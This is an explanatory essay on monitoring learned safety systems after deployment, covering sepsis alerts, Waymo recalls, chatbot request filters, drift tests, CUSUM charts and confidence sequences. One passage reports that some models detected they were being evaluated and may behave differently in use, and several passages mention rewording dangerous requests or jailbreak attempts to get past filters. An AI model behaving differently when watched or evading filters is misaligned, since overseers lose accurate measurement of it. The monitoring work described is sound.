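# Monitoring learned safety systems after deployment and detecting their rare failures

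## What is monitored after deployment, and the terms used

A learned safety system uses a trained model to perform a function on which people's safety depends. Engineers fit the model to many examples rather than writing its rules by hand, and they have to measure how it behaves on new examples. Monitoring after deployment continues that measurement once the system is in use.

Driving software is the most visible example. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs taxis driven by software, and a wrong decision by that software can injure a passenger or anyone else on the road.

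Hospitals use clinical alerts such as the Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic Systems. The model gives each patient a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes and warns staff when the score passes a threshold. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to severe infection, and early treatment improves the odds of survival. By Epic's own count, 731 hospitals were using the model's current version in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

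A filter on a chatbot does a similar job for text. The filter is a model that reads each request before the chatbot answers and blocks requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a weapon.

### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Developers test such systems before release, usually on a fixed set of cases in controlled conditions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the limits of these tests. A model may give different responses to the same input, and users interact with it in more ways than a test can include. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

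The sepsis alert poses a simpler problem, which is that hospitals differ. Several health systems tested the first version on their own patients and found that it performed poorly. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients in which that version had a sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) of 33% at the standard threshold.

Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The new version ranked patients by risk about as well as Epic had reported, or better. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of cases with Emory's threshold, and local data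 were needed to discover this.

Some hazardous conditions are discovered only after deployment. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Waymo restricted its cars' operation in bad weather the same day and then recalled 3,791 vehicles for a software change. The full remedy was still in development when the Los Angeles Times published *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

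Fixes to a deployed system also need monitoring. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, was investigating whether Waymo's cars still ran school-bus stop signs after a 2025 software recall (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

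Few makers of medical AI seem to plan for monitoring after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

### Cases, failures and harm

A *case* is one occasion on which the system must act or decide, such as a request, a patient-hour or a mile driven. *Exposure* is the total number of cases, hours or miles over which failures could have occurred. The *failure rate* follows from it:

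failure rate = failures ÷ exposure

The choice of unit, such as a hospitalisation or a single prediction, can change how well a model appears to perform. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the Epic alert over 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area without showing its scores to staff. They measured its AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Counting each prediction as a case, rather than each hospitalisation, lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.62 and raised the number of false alerts for every true one from 6 to 24.

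Part of that gap comes from hindsight. For patients who developed sepsis, the count by hospitalisation used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, a window clinicians cannot identify in advance. Wong and colleagues, who used locally tuned versions and a 12-hour horizon, found a smaller drop, from 0.82–0.92 across their sites to 0.75–0.85.

The *outcome*, or label, is the confirmed truth about a case, which people use to judge the system's output. Even a medical outcome depends on how it is defined. Both studies used the Sepsis-3 criteria, but Wong and colleagues measured organ dysfunction with the full version of a standard score and Tuttle and colleagues used a shorter one, so the same patient could count as a sepsis case in one study and not in the other. Dolin and colleagues point out that outcomes after deployment are often delayed, costly or unavailable. A chatbot filter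 may have no outcome until a person reads and judges the request.

A *miss* is a dangerous case that the system fails to recognise or act on. In the Boston data the alert gave advance warning of 650 of the 1,049 sepsis cases, and the other 399 (38%) were misses. The flooded road was a miss of another sort. The software recognised the hazard and slowed the car but still let it drive into the water, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*

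An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The car that entered the flood had nobody in it and nobody was injured, so that event was a near miss if harm means injury to people. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries, so that event was an incident. Usage varies a good deal. Rao and colleagues cite complaints that "AI incident" is a new term without a clear definition and that each incident database applies its own criteria, which limits what anyone can infer from their counts.

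### A worked example: the filter

The following figures are invented, and chosen for easy arithmetic. A filter handles 1,000,000 requests a day. One request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the filter misses 1% of the dangerous ones:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 10

So 1,000 dangerous requests arrive each day. The filter blocks 990 of them and lets 10 through, which comes to 3,650 in a year.

This filter's failure rate depends on which exposure is used as the denominator. The filter misses 1 in 100 dangerous requests, which is 1 in 100,000 requests of any kind. An operator could truthfully advertise that 99.999% of requests are handled without a miss, even though one dangerous request in a hundred gets through. Anyone reporting a failure rate therefore has to include its denominator.

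### Three ways in which the cases can change

The filter's rate of 10 misses a day holds only while its conditions stay the same. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system meets in use and those developers used to train or test it. It can arise between places, as when a hospital adopts a model trained on another hospital's data, or over time in one place. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of shift, using X for the input, Y for the correct answer, P(X) for how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X) for the probability of each answer given the input.

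In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct answers, P(Y | X), stays the same. This can happen when a model trained on elderly patients is used for younger ones, or when equipment changes. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* (Leung, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) studies models that use data from continuous glucose monitors, where a new sensor or a change in patients' behavior can alter the readings.

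In *label shift*, the share of dangerous cases (P(Y)) changes, but the way dangerous and safe cases look (P(X | Y)) stays the same. The standard example is an outbreak that raises the number of people with a disease.

*Concept shift*, also called concept drift, is a change in the relation between input and correct answer. P(Y | X) changes even if P(X) does not. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, a 2024 survey, gives the example of hazy patches on a chest X-ray that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

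The filter can undergo all three. A fifth of all requests, dangerous ones included, might begin to arrive in a language in which the filter misses 10% of dangerous requests. The share of dangerous requests might double. Or someone might disclose a flaw in widely used software, so that 50 questions a day that used to be harmless become dangerous, and the filter passes all 50.

| Situation | Dangerous requests a day | Misses a day | Misses per dangerous request |
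|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Inputs change (new language) | 1,000 | 28 | 2.8% |
| Share of dangerous cases doubles | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |
| Relation changes (disclosed flaw) | 1,050 | 60 | 5.7% |

The disclosed flaw does the most damage here, and a monitor that examined only the text of incoming requests would detect nothing new. When the share of dangerous requests doubles, twice as many get through, even though the filter still catches the same fraction of them.

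A *harmful shift* is one that raises the error rate by more than a stated tolerance. Not every shift is harmful. If the filter worked as well in the new language as in the old, the inputs would have changed but the misses would not. Dolin and colleagues test separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ, that is, whether M₀ − M₁ > τ, where M₀ is a measure such as accuracy before deployment and M₁ is the same measure afterwards. The system's operators have to choose both the measure and τ. In the table, the doubling counts as harmful if the tolerance applies to misses per request, but not if it applies to misses per dangerous request.

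Real shifts are rarely this simple. In April 2020 the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alert after nurses reported too many warnings. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the spurious alerts to changes in the patients during the pandemic, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of these researchers chaired the committee that decided to switch off the alert.

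In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but the daily share who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, which burdened staff whether or not the alerts were right. These counts are good evidence that something had changed, but they cannot show that the model was making more errors, because the researchers did not measure its accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and this alone could explain why a larger share triggered alerts.

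Some failures occur without any shift. Guan and colleagues distinguish gradual drift from a single anomalous input, such as an unreadable image or an extreme laboratory value, which can produce a confident wrong answer even when other inputs are normal.

### The NIST report and its categories

The broadest recent survey of the field is the report by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026. They define monitoring as any measurement, possibly continuous, of a system after it has entered at least partial operation. They cover only the system and the components that interact with it directly, and leave out matters such as how widely people adopt AI. They write mainly about generative AI but consider the ideas relevant to other machine learning.

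Their evidence comes from three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme and arrived at six categories of monitoring. The last column of the table below applies each category to the filter.

| Category | What it measures | A question about the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Does it still catch 99% of dangerous requests? |
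| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Do requests bypass it when a server fails? |
| Human factors | The quality and transparency of people's interactions with the system | Can users tell why it blocked a harmless request? |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Can someone reword a dangerous request so that it passes? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Does the operator keep the records that the law requires? |
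| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide effects on human flourishing | Does it cut whole groups off from useful information? |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. If attackers learn to reword their requests, the filter has a security problem and a higher miss rate.

The report's main finding, a judgement drawn from practitioners and literature up to mid-2025, is that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are still "nascent". The workshop quotations come from notes, and the literature search started from papers that NIST's experts already knew. The report is useful evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it did not test whether any method works. It may also have missed usable methods that exist under other names in research outside AI. For example, Dolin and colleagues cite work that tracks the inputs of medical AI with control charts,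 a long-established tool of industrial quality control.

Functionality is the most important category for what follows. Practitioners reported in this category that they lack confirmed outcomes to check against, have no agreed baseline or threshold for action, and struggle to detect drift. The work divides into three tasks. The first is noticing change, in the cases or in the error rate, soon enough to act on it. The second is bounding a low failure rate, which means working out how high the true rate could be when the record contains few or no failures. This can require a very large exposure. The third is learning from single failures by finding them, establishing their causes and checking that the correction works.

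## Detecting changes in the inputs

An operator sees a system's inputs at once but may wait a long time to learn whether its outputs were right. A bank that lends to 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5% expects about five defaults, but may have to wait 12 months to count them. Meanwhile, it can check whether current applicants resemble the customers whose records it used to build the model. Banks do this periodically, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, notes that without outcomes an operator often cannot calculate accuracy. The operator can then monitor only the inputs and the model's predictions.

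### The procedure

Most input monitors work in five steps:

1. Keep a reference sample of cases from a period when the system was working acceptably.
2. Collect a window of recent cases, such as the last 1,000 requests or yesterday's patients.
3. Reduce each case to one or more numbers.
4. Compute a distance between the two sets of numbers.
5. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

A larger reference sample can make detection much more reliable. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested monitors on models that filter chatbot requests. In one experiment, 30% of the requests gradually changed. A monitor detected this in 4 of 10 trials with 100 reference cases and in all 10 with 500. A longer window of recent cases also helps detect small changes, but the monitor responds more slowly because old cases take longer to leave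 the window.

The third step is easy for a patient record, which already contains numbers such as age and blood pressure. For text and images, operators often use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from each item so that similar items get similar lists. The filter Llama Guard 3, for example, produces 4,096 numbers per request. Using the monitored model's own output, such as a filter's danger score, takes less computation. The same test can give different results on different representations, as *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes.

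To set the threshold, an operator can run the monitor on data in which nothing has changed and see how large the distance gets by chance. Leong did this with 50 unchanged streams of requests and set the threshold so that only about 3% of them exceeded it.

The operator must also decide whether the reference stays fixed. A fixed reference eventually differs from current traffic for harmless reasons, and Leong recommends a rolling one for long deployments. But a slow harmful change can enter a rolling reference before the distance is large enough to trigger an alarm.

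### Four ways to measure the distance

The *population stability index* is the usual choice in banking. The operator sorts cases into groups and compares each group's share of the reference sample, q, with its share of the recent window, p:

PSI = sum over all groups of (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

A common rule of thumb is that an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial one. Suppose that requests in one language rise from 1% to 20% of all requests to the invented chatbot filter. The index is then 0.19 × ln(20) + (−0.19) × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.99), or about 0.61. If the reference sample had contained no requests in that language, the index would be infinite.

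The rule of thumb does not account for the number of cases and groups, which du Pisanie and colleagues list among the index's weaknesses. With ten groups and a window of 100 cases, the index averages about 0.09 even when nothing has changed. With 10,000 cases that average falls to about 0.0009, so an index far larger than chance would explain could still count as "no substantial change".

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* (KS test) needs no groups. For any value x, let F(x) be the share of cases with a value of x or less. The test finds the largest gap between the two samples:

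D = largest value of |F_reference(x) − F_recent(x)|

Suppose 90% of the filter's reference scores are 0.2 or lower, compared with 75% of its recent scores, and the gap is smaller at every other score. Then D is 0.15. With two samples of n cases each, a test at the 5% level (a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed) raises an alarm when D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2 ÷ n). That limit is 0.19 for 100 cases and 0.06 for 1,000, so a D of 0.15 would raise an alarm with samples of 1,000 but not with samples of 100.

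The KS test handles one number per case. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole lists of numbers, such as embeddings. It starts from a measure of similarity between two cases x and y, usually

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² ÷ 2σ²)

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two lists and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical cases score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. The method then averages over pairs of different cases:

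MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If the average similarity is 0.60 among the old cases, 0.58 among the new ones and 0.50 between old and new, the result is 0.18. With no shift, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero. To find out how large a value chance can produce, the operator pools the two samples, then repeatedly shuffles them, splits them again and recalculates the result. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) uses 100 shuffles, and Leong used 1,000. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so the method takes a lot of computation for large samples.

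A fourth approach is to train a *classifier to tell old cases from new*. The operator labels reference cases 0 and recent cases 1, trains a model on half of each sample and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the model can do no better than guessing. Suppose it sorts 540 of 1,000 held-out cases correctly. Guessing would be at least that far from 500 only about 1% of the time, so the samples probably differ. This method also lets the operator look at the cases the classifier was most confident were new.

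### How well the methods work

The best-known comparison of detection methods is *Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018). They took two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs, and altered the test images, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing one class. They varied the strength of the change and the share of images affected (10%, 50% or 100%). Each method received between 10 and 10,000 images and was run at the 5% significance level, with results averaged over five random splits of the data.

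| Method | Shifts detected with 100 images | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the image classifier's class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best-performing method compares the probabilities that the deployed classifier already assigns to each class, so an operator can add it to an existing system without training anything new. The size of the shift mattered more than the choice of method. With 100 images, the best-performing method detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones. With 10,000 images, it still detected only 54% of small shifts. When only a tenth of the images had changed, it detected 25% of shifts with 100 images and 66% with 10,000.

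These were artificial changes to simple images, and Rabanser and colleagues left text to future work. *DetAIL* (2022) reports that a 2021 study tried the KS test and a test related to MMD on document embeddings and concluded that text needed its own detectors. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) later compared the KS test and MMD on three ways of turning documents into numbers.

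A more recent comparison, *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), uses three datasets with shifts that are known to reduce models' accuracy. It gives each method only 10, 20 or 50 cases and sets the false-alarm level at 10%. The table shows how often three methods raised an alarm with 50 cases. The MMD in this comparison learns its measure of similarity from the data.

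| Method | Heart-disease records from other hospitals | Newly collected photographs | Lymph-node slides from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD | 27% | 5% | 69% |

No method is best in every case. The photographs come from CIFAR-10.1, a collection that differs only subtly from the older one it imitates, yet models make more mistakes on it. On these photographs, all three methods raised alarms about as often as they might have if nothing had changed, or less often. Methods that compare the predictions of several models did much better (68% to 83%), but they use more than the inputs. Samples of 50 are very small, so these results cannot establish how the methods would perform on the thousands of cases that a busy system handles each day.

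For text, Leong's experiments are the most relevant to safety. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known attempts to get around a chatbot's restrictions. A KS test compared the filter's scores on the latest 100 or 200 prompts with its scores at the start of the stream. All 800 streams eventually set off an alarm. In 106 of them, the alarm came before the change or a matching stream with no change also set one off, which leaves 694 valid detections (87%). With the 100-prompt window, the average delay was 40 prompts.

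Detection delays varied with the filter. A switch to Singlish, the English-based vernacular of Singapore, took 32 prompts to detect on one filter and 94 on another. MMD on the filters' embeddings detected the change in all 120 streams Leong tried it on, as soon as the window contained only changed prompts. Its false-alarm rate was between 0% and 10%, depending on the filter.

This is a single-author preprint, and its choice of prompts made the change easier to detect. Most of the changed prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so even a filter that worked perfectly would have given the two sets very different scores. Leong says that the experiment measures detection of a change in scores, not of a loss in accuracy. The changed prompts also arrived all at once. In a simulation of mixed traffic, about 20% of prompts had to change before the KS test detected the change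 in 80% of runs.

### The cost of many tests

A hospital model may have dozens of inputs, and an operator will want to know which of them has changed. Suppose the operator tests 50 independent features every day, each at the 1% level. On a day when nothing has changed, the chance that at least one test raises an alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39

At that rate, staff would see false alarms on about 144 days a year and would soon learn to ignore them. Real features are rarely independent (heart rate and temperature rise together, for instance), and when they aren't, the chance of a false alarm on a given day can be anywhere from 1% to 50%.

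The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each of the 50 tests would then have a false-alarm rate of 0.01 ÷ 50 = 0.0002, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day would be no more than 1%, whether or not the features are related. The stricter tests are less sensitive, so each needs about 1.8 times as many cases to detect the same change in one feature with the same reliability.

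An operator could instead run one MMD test on all the features together. Rabanser and colleagues expected this to beat a series of corrected KS tests but found the two about equal. Neither approach fully accounts for repeating the test over time. A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate still produces three or four false alarms a year. To limit the total over a long deployment, the operator needs sequential tests, whose alarms remain valid under continuous checking.

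### Harmless alarms and dangerous silence

An input test shows only whether two samples differ, not whether the shift is harmful.

Rabanser and colleagues used photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides, training a classifier on half of the angles and then running it on the other half. The shift tests correctly reported a clear shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests also found a shift in the original digit collection, whose training and test sets are supposed to be interchangeable. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, a difference that was highly statistically significant but harmless.

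Hospital data can behave in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then evaluated it in half-year steps. The patients changed over time, but the model's performance hardly fell. Most of the methods they compared were more prone to false alarms on this data than their own, which they had designed to ignore harmless shifts. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, had already argued that such tests raise many false alarms because they don't take the classifier into account. A large change in a feature may not affect performance if the feature has little influence on the model's decisions.

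Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can cause false alarms. Leong set a KS threshold for one filter on uniform prompts and then ran it on a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. It fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the threshold on representative traffic, so an operator with a representative sample can fix at least this problem.

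Large samples make the problem worse because they let a test detect differences too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank whose customers were 50% male when it built its model and are now 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers, a KS test rejects the hypothesis of no change with a p-value of 0.15% (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed). This calculation treats the original 50% as exact. Allowing for chance in both samples raises the p-value to about 2.5%, which is still significant at the 5% level.

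The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose that only 1 request in 1,000 changes. Call the old mixture of requests P and the mixture among the changed requests R. The new mixture is then 99.9% P and 0.1% R. For any event A, meaning any yes-or-no property of a request such as "longer than 50 words",

new frequency of A − old frequency of A = 0.001 × (frequency of A in R − frequency of A in P)

The bracket always lies between −1 and 1, so no event's frequency can move by more than 0.001. For an event that used to occur about half the time, the number of cases needed in each sample is roughly

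n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 3.9 million

The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, which is the probability of an alarm when the change is real. At the filter's volume, a full recent sample would take about four days to collect. If all the changed requests were dangerous and the filter missed every one, 4,000 dangerous requests would get through in that time instead of the usual 40. A test this sensitive would also raise alarms about 0.1-percentage-point differences in anything else, such as the share of requests sent at weekends.

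Rare events are easier to monitor. Suppose the filter blocks 0.1% of requests, and the number of dangerous requests doubles so that it now blocks 0.2%. The operator can detect this with about 24,000 requests in each sample, which is a little over half an hour of traffic. The population stability index is 0.0007, too small to count as a change under the banking rule. But the count of blocked requests rises only if the filter classifies the new requests as dangerous. Requests that it wrongly passes don't change the count, and the operator could detect them in the inputs only by guessing in advance which rare property they share.

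No sample size helps against a concept shift that leaves the inputs as they were, like the disclosed software flaw.

### Why monitor inputs at all

Input monitoring is still useful, mainly because it takes little effort and works quickly. It can start on the first day, before any outcomes exist, and can detect a large change from few cases. For example, a hospital would have needed only about 135 patients from before the pandemic rise in sepsis alerts and 135 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, from 9% to 21% of patients, at the 5% significance level. Confirming which of those patients had sepsis would have taken longer.

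Its clearest use is catching broken data feeds. If a software update makes a hospital's thermometers report in Celsius to a model that expects Fahrenheit, a normal temperature arrives as 37 instead of 98.6, and every new reading falls below every reading in the reference sample. If nothing had changed, the chance that two new readings would both be lower than all the readings in a reference sample of 1,000 is about 1 in 500,000, so the operator could stop the model after two patients. A field that suddenly arrives empty, or a camera that sends the same frame repeatedly, is just as easy to detect.

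Some measurement faults look like ordinary changes in the population. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats customers with more than two recent credit enquiries as high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's record for marketing purposes, which adds one enquiry to each. The model now rates many customers as riskier although nothing about them has changed. A stability index would register the shift, but it cannot distinguish a change in the customers from one in how the bank measures them, so somebody has to look at the data to find out.

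## Detecting a rise in the error rate when outcomes are known

When people confirm the outcomes of at least some cases, an operator can count errors directly. This can reveal changes that input tests cannot, such as the disclosed software flaw. But outcomes arrive a few at a time, and after each one the operator has to decide whether there have been more errors than chance would explain.

### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

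Suppose reviewers confirm 100 dangerous requests a day, and the operator tests every day whether the filter's miss rate has risen above 1%. False alarms build up over repeated tests, just as they do over many features. If each test uses the 5% level and the miss rate stays at 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%.

Pooling all the outcomes since launch and retesting the total slows this growth but doesn't stop it. Ten tests at the 5% level, equally spaced as the data accumulate, have about a 19% chance of giving at least one false alarm, and an operator who keeps testing forever is certain to get one.

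Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated the problem with a simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They generated streams of yes-or-no results with a true rate of 60% and calculated an ordinary lower bound on that rate, which should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met this standard when they calculated it once, at a fixed sample size. When they recalculated it as each stream grew to 1,000 results, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of the streams.

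The Bonferroni correction works poorly because the series of tests has no fixed end. An operator could assign half of a 10% allowance to the first test, a quarter to the second and so on, but the tenth test would then run at the 0.01% level and detect very little. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried a correction in which the allowance shrinks more slowly, but it still gave wider bounds than a method designed for continuous checking.

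### The cumulative sum chart

The *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, comes from industrial quality control and dates from 1954. The operator chooses two error rates in advance: the normal one and a raised one worth detecting. Each labelled case then changes a running score S:

S_new = max(0, S_old + ln(P₁ ÷ P₀))

Here P₁ is the probability of the observed result at the raised rate, and P₀ is its probability at the normal rate. The score starts at 0, and the operator raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold h.

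Take the filter, with a normal miss rate of 1% and a raised one of 3%, and count only confirmed dangerous requests as cases. A miss adds ln(0.03 ÷ 0.01), or 1.10, to the score. A correct block adds ln(0.97 ÷ 0.99), or −0.0204, so one miss outweighs about 54 correct blocks. While the miss rate is 1%, the score tends to fall back to zero. At 3% it rises by an average of

0.03 × 1.0986 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.0132 per case

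Without the floor at zero, a year of good results would make the score so negative that a new fault could cause many failures before triggering an alarm.

The threshold h controls false alarms. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that the average number of cases before a false alarm is at least e^h. To keep that average at 10,000 or more, the operator sets h to ln(10,000), or about 9.2. Detection then takes about 9.2 ÷ 0.0132, or 700 labelled cases, in which the filter would miss about 21 dangerous requests instead of the usual 7. At 100 confirmed dangerous requests a day, detection takes a week. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) proves the same bound for a version of the chart designed for changes that grow over time.

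The guarantee is very cautious here, since direct calculation shows that false alarms would actually be more than a million cases apart on average. An operator who calculated or simulated the false-alarm rate could lower the threshold to about 4.2, still keep false alarms about 10,000 cases apart, and detect the rise in fewer than 300 cases.

A false alarm can also occur well before the average number of cases. If that average were exactly 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 cases would be roughly 10%. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) instead derives thresholds that limit the probability of any false alarm over a fixed number of cases, which suits a trial period with a set end.

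The chart needs far more data when errors are rare. Suppose the operator counts requests of any kind and wants to detect a rise from 1 miss in 100,000 to 3, with false alarms at least 10 million requests apart on average. The threshold is now ln(10,000,000), or 16.1, and after the rise the score gains only 0.000013 per request, so detection takes about 1.2 million labelled requests. The filter handles that many in 30 hours, but reviewers spending 30 seconds on each would need about 10,000 hours. Choosing which requests to label can save much of this work.

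The operator also has to choose the raised rate carefully, because the chart can be slow to detect smaller rises. In a chart designed to detect a rise from 1% to 3%, the score's gains and losses cancel out on average at a miss rate of about 1.8%. If the miss rate rises only to 1.5% and stays there, the score still tends to fall, and the chart may take a very long time to raise an alarm.

### Confidence sequences

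A 95% *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds on the error rate, one after each case, with a 95% chance that all of them are right. An ordinary 95% confidence bound has that chance only at one moment that the operator fixed in advance. The operator can therefore check a confidence sequence and act on it at any time, but each of its bounds has to be wider than an ordinary one.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to detect harmful shifts. Their rule is to raise an alarm when

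L_t > U₀ + τ

U₀ is an upper confidence bound on the original error rate, calculated once from labelled data. L_t is the lower bound, after t labelled cases, on the error rate during deployment, and τ is the tolerance. If U₀ has a 2.5% chance of being too low, and the sequence of lower bounds has a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the operator monitors. This limit holds for any kind of shift, provided that the measure of error has a fixed range, such as 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a mistake.

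For example, suppose the filter missed 100 of 10,000 dangerous requests in its original test. The upper bound on its miss rate is about 1.2%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the alarm goes off when the lower bound on the current miss rate exceeds 2.2%. If the true rate is now 3%, even an ordinary one-time bound would need about 1,700 cases to reach 2.2%, and a confidence sequence needs more. CUSUM is faster because it uses rates chosen in advance and does not account for uncertainty about the original rate.

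Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the rule on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. They fed it clean or altered images in batches of 50 and ran the test 50 times for each type of image. Clean images caused no apparent loss of accuracy. Moving the digit within the image was the only alteration that was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to a human. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the heaviest was consistently harmful.

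The method can be slow to detect a rise in the error rate late in a long deployment. When the error rate can vary over time, L_t is a bound on its average since monitoring began, and a long good record keeps that average low after the rate rises. Suppose the filter misses 1% of its first 10,000 labelled cases and 3% from then on. Its average miss rate passes 2.2% only after another 15,000 cases, which takes 150 days at 100 cases a day.

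One remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm as soon as any test raises one. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the operator can expect false alarms eventually, but on average at least 1/δ cases will pass before the first. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to harmful shifts and finds that larger increases in error are detected sooner on average.

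### Combining true and predicted outcomes

Confirmed outcomes are often expensive, while unlabelled cases are plentiful. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule to use both. A second model, which may be a larger one, predicts the correct label for every case. The deployed model's *predicted error* on a case is 1 if its answer disagrees with that predicted label and 0 if it agrees. The estimated error rate in each period is

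η × (average predicted error on unlabelled cases) + average over labelled cases of (true error − η × predicted error)

The first part is computed from many cases but may be biased, because the second model makes mistakes. The second part uses the labelled cases to estimate that bias and remove it. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on predictions, and at η = 0 it uses only the true outcomes.

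Suppose a second model labels 1,500 of the filter's cases and disagrees with the filter on 4% of them. Reviewers check 100 other cases and find that the filter was wrong on 6%, while the second model disagrees with the filter on 5% of the same cases. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 4% + (6% − 5%) = 5%. The 100 reviewed cases alone would give an estimate of 6%, with much more random variation than the combined estimate if the second model is usually right.

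The estimate is correct on average no matter how poor the second model is, because the expected values of the two predicted terms cancel. Zhang and colleagues build the bounds L_t and U₀ from these estimates and keep the same alarm rule and false-alarm guarantee. The operator may adjust η over time, but only using earlier data.

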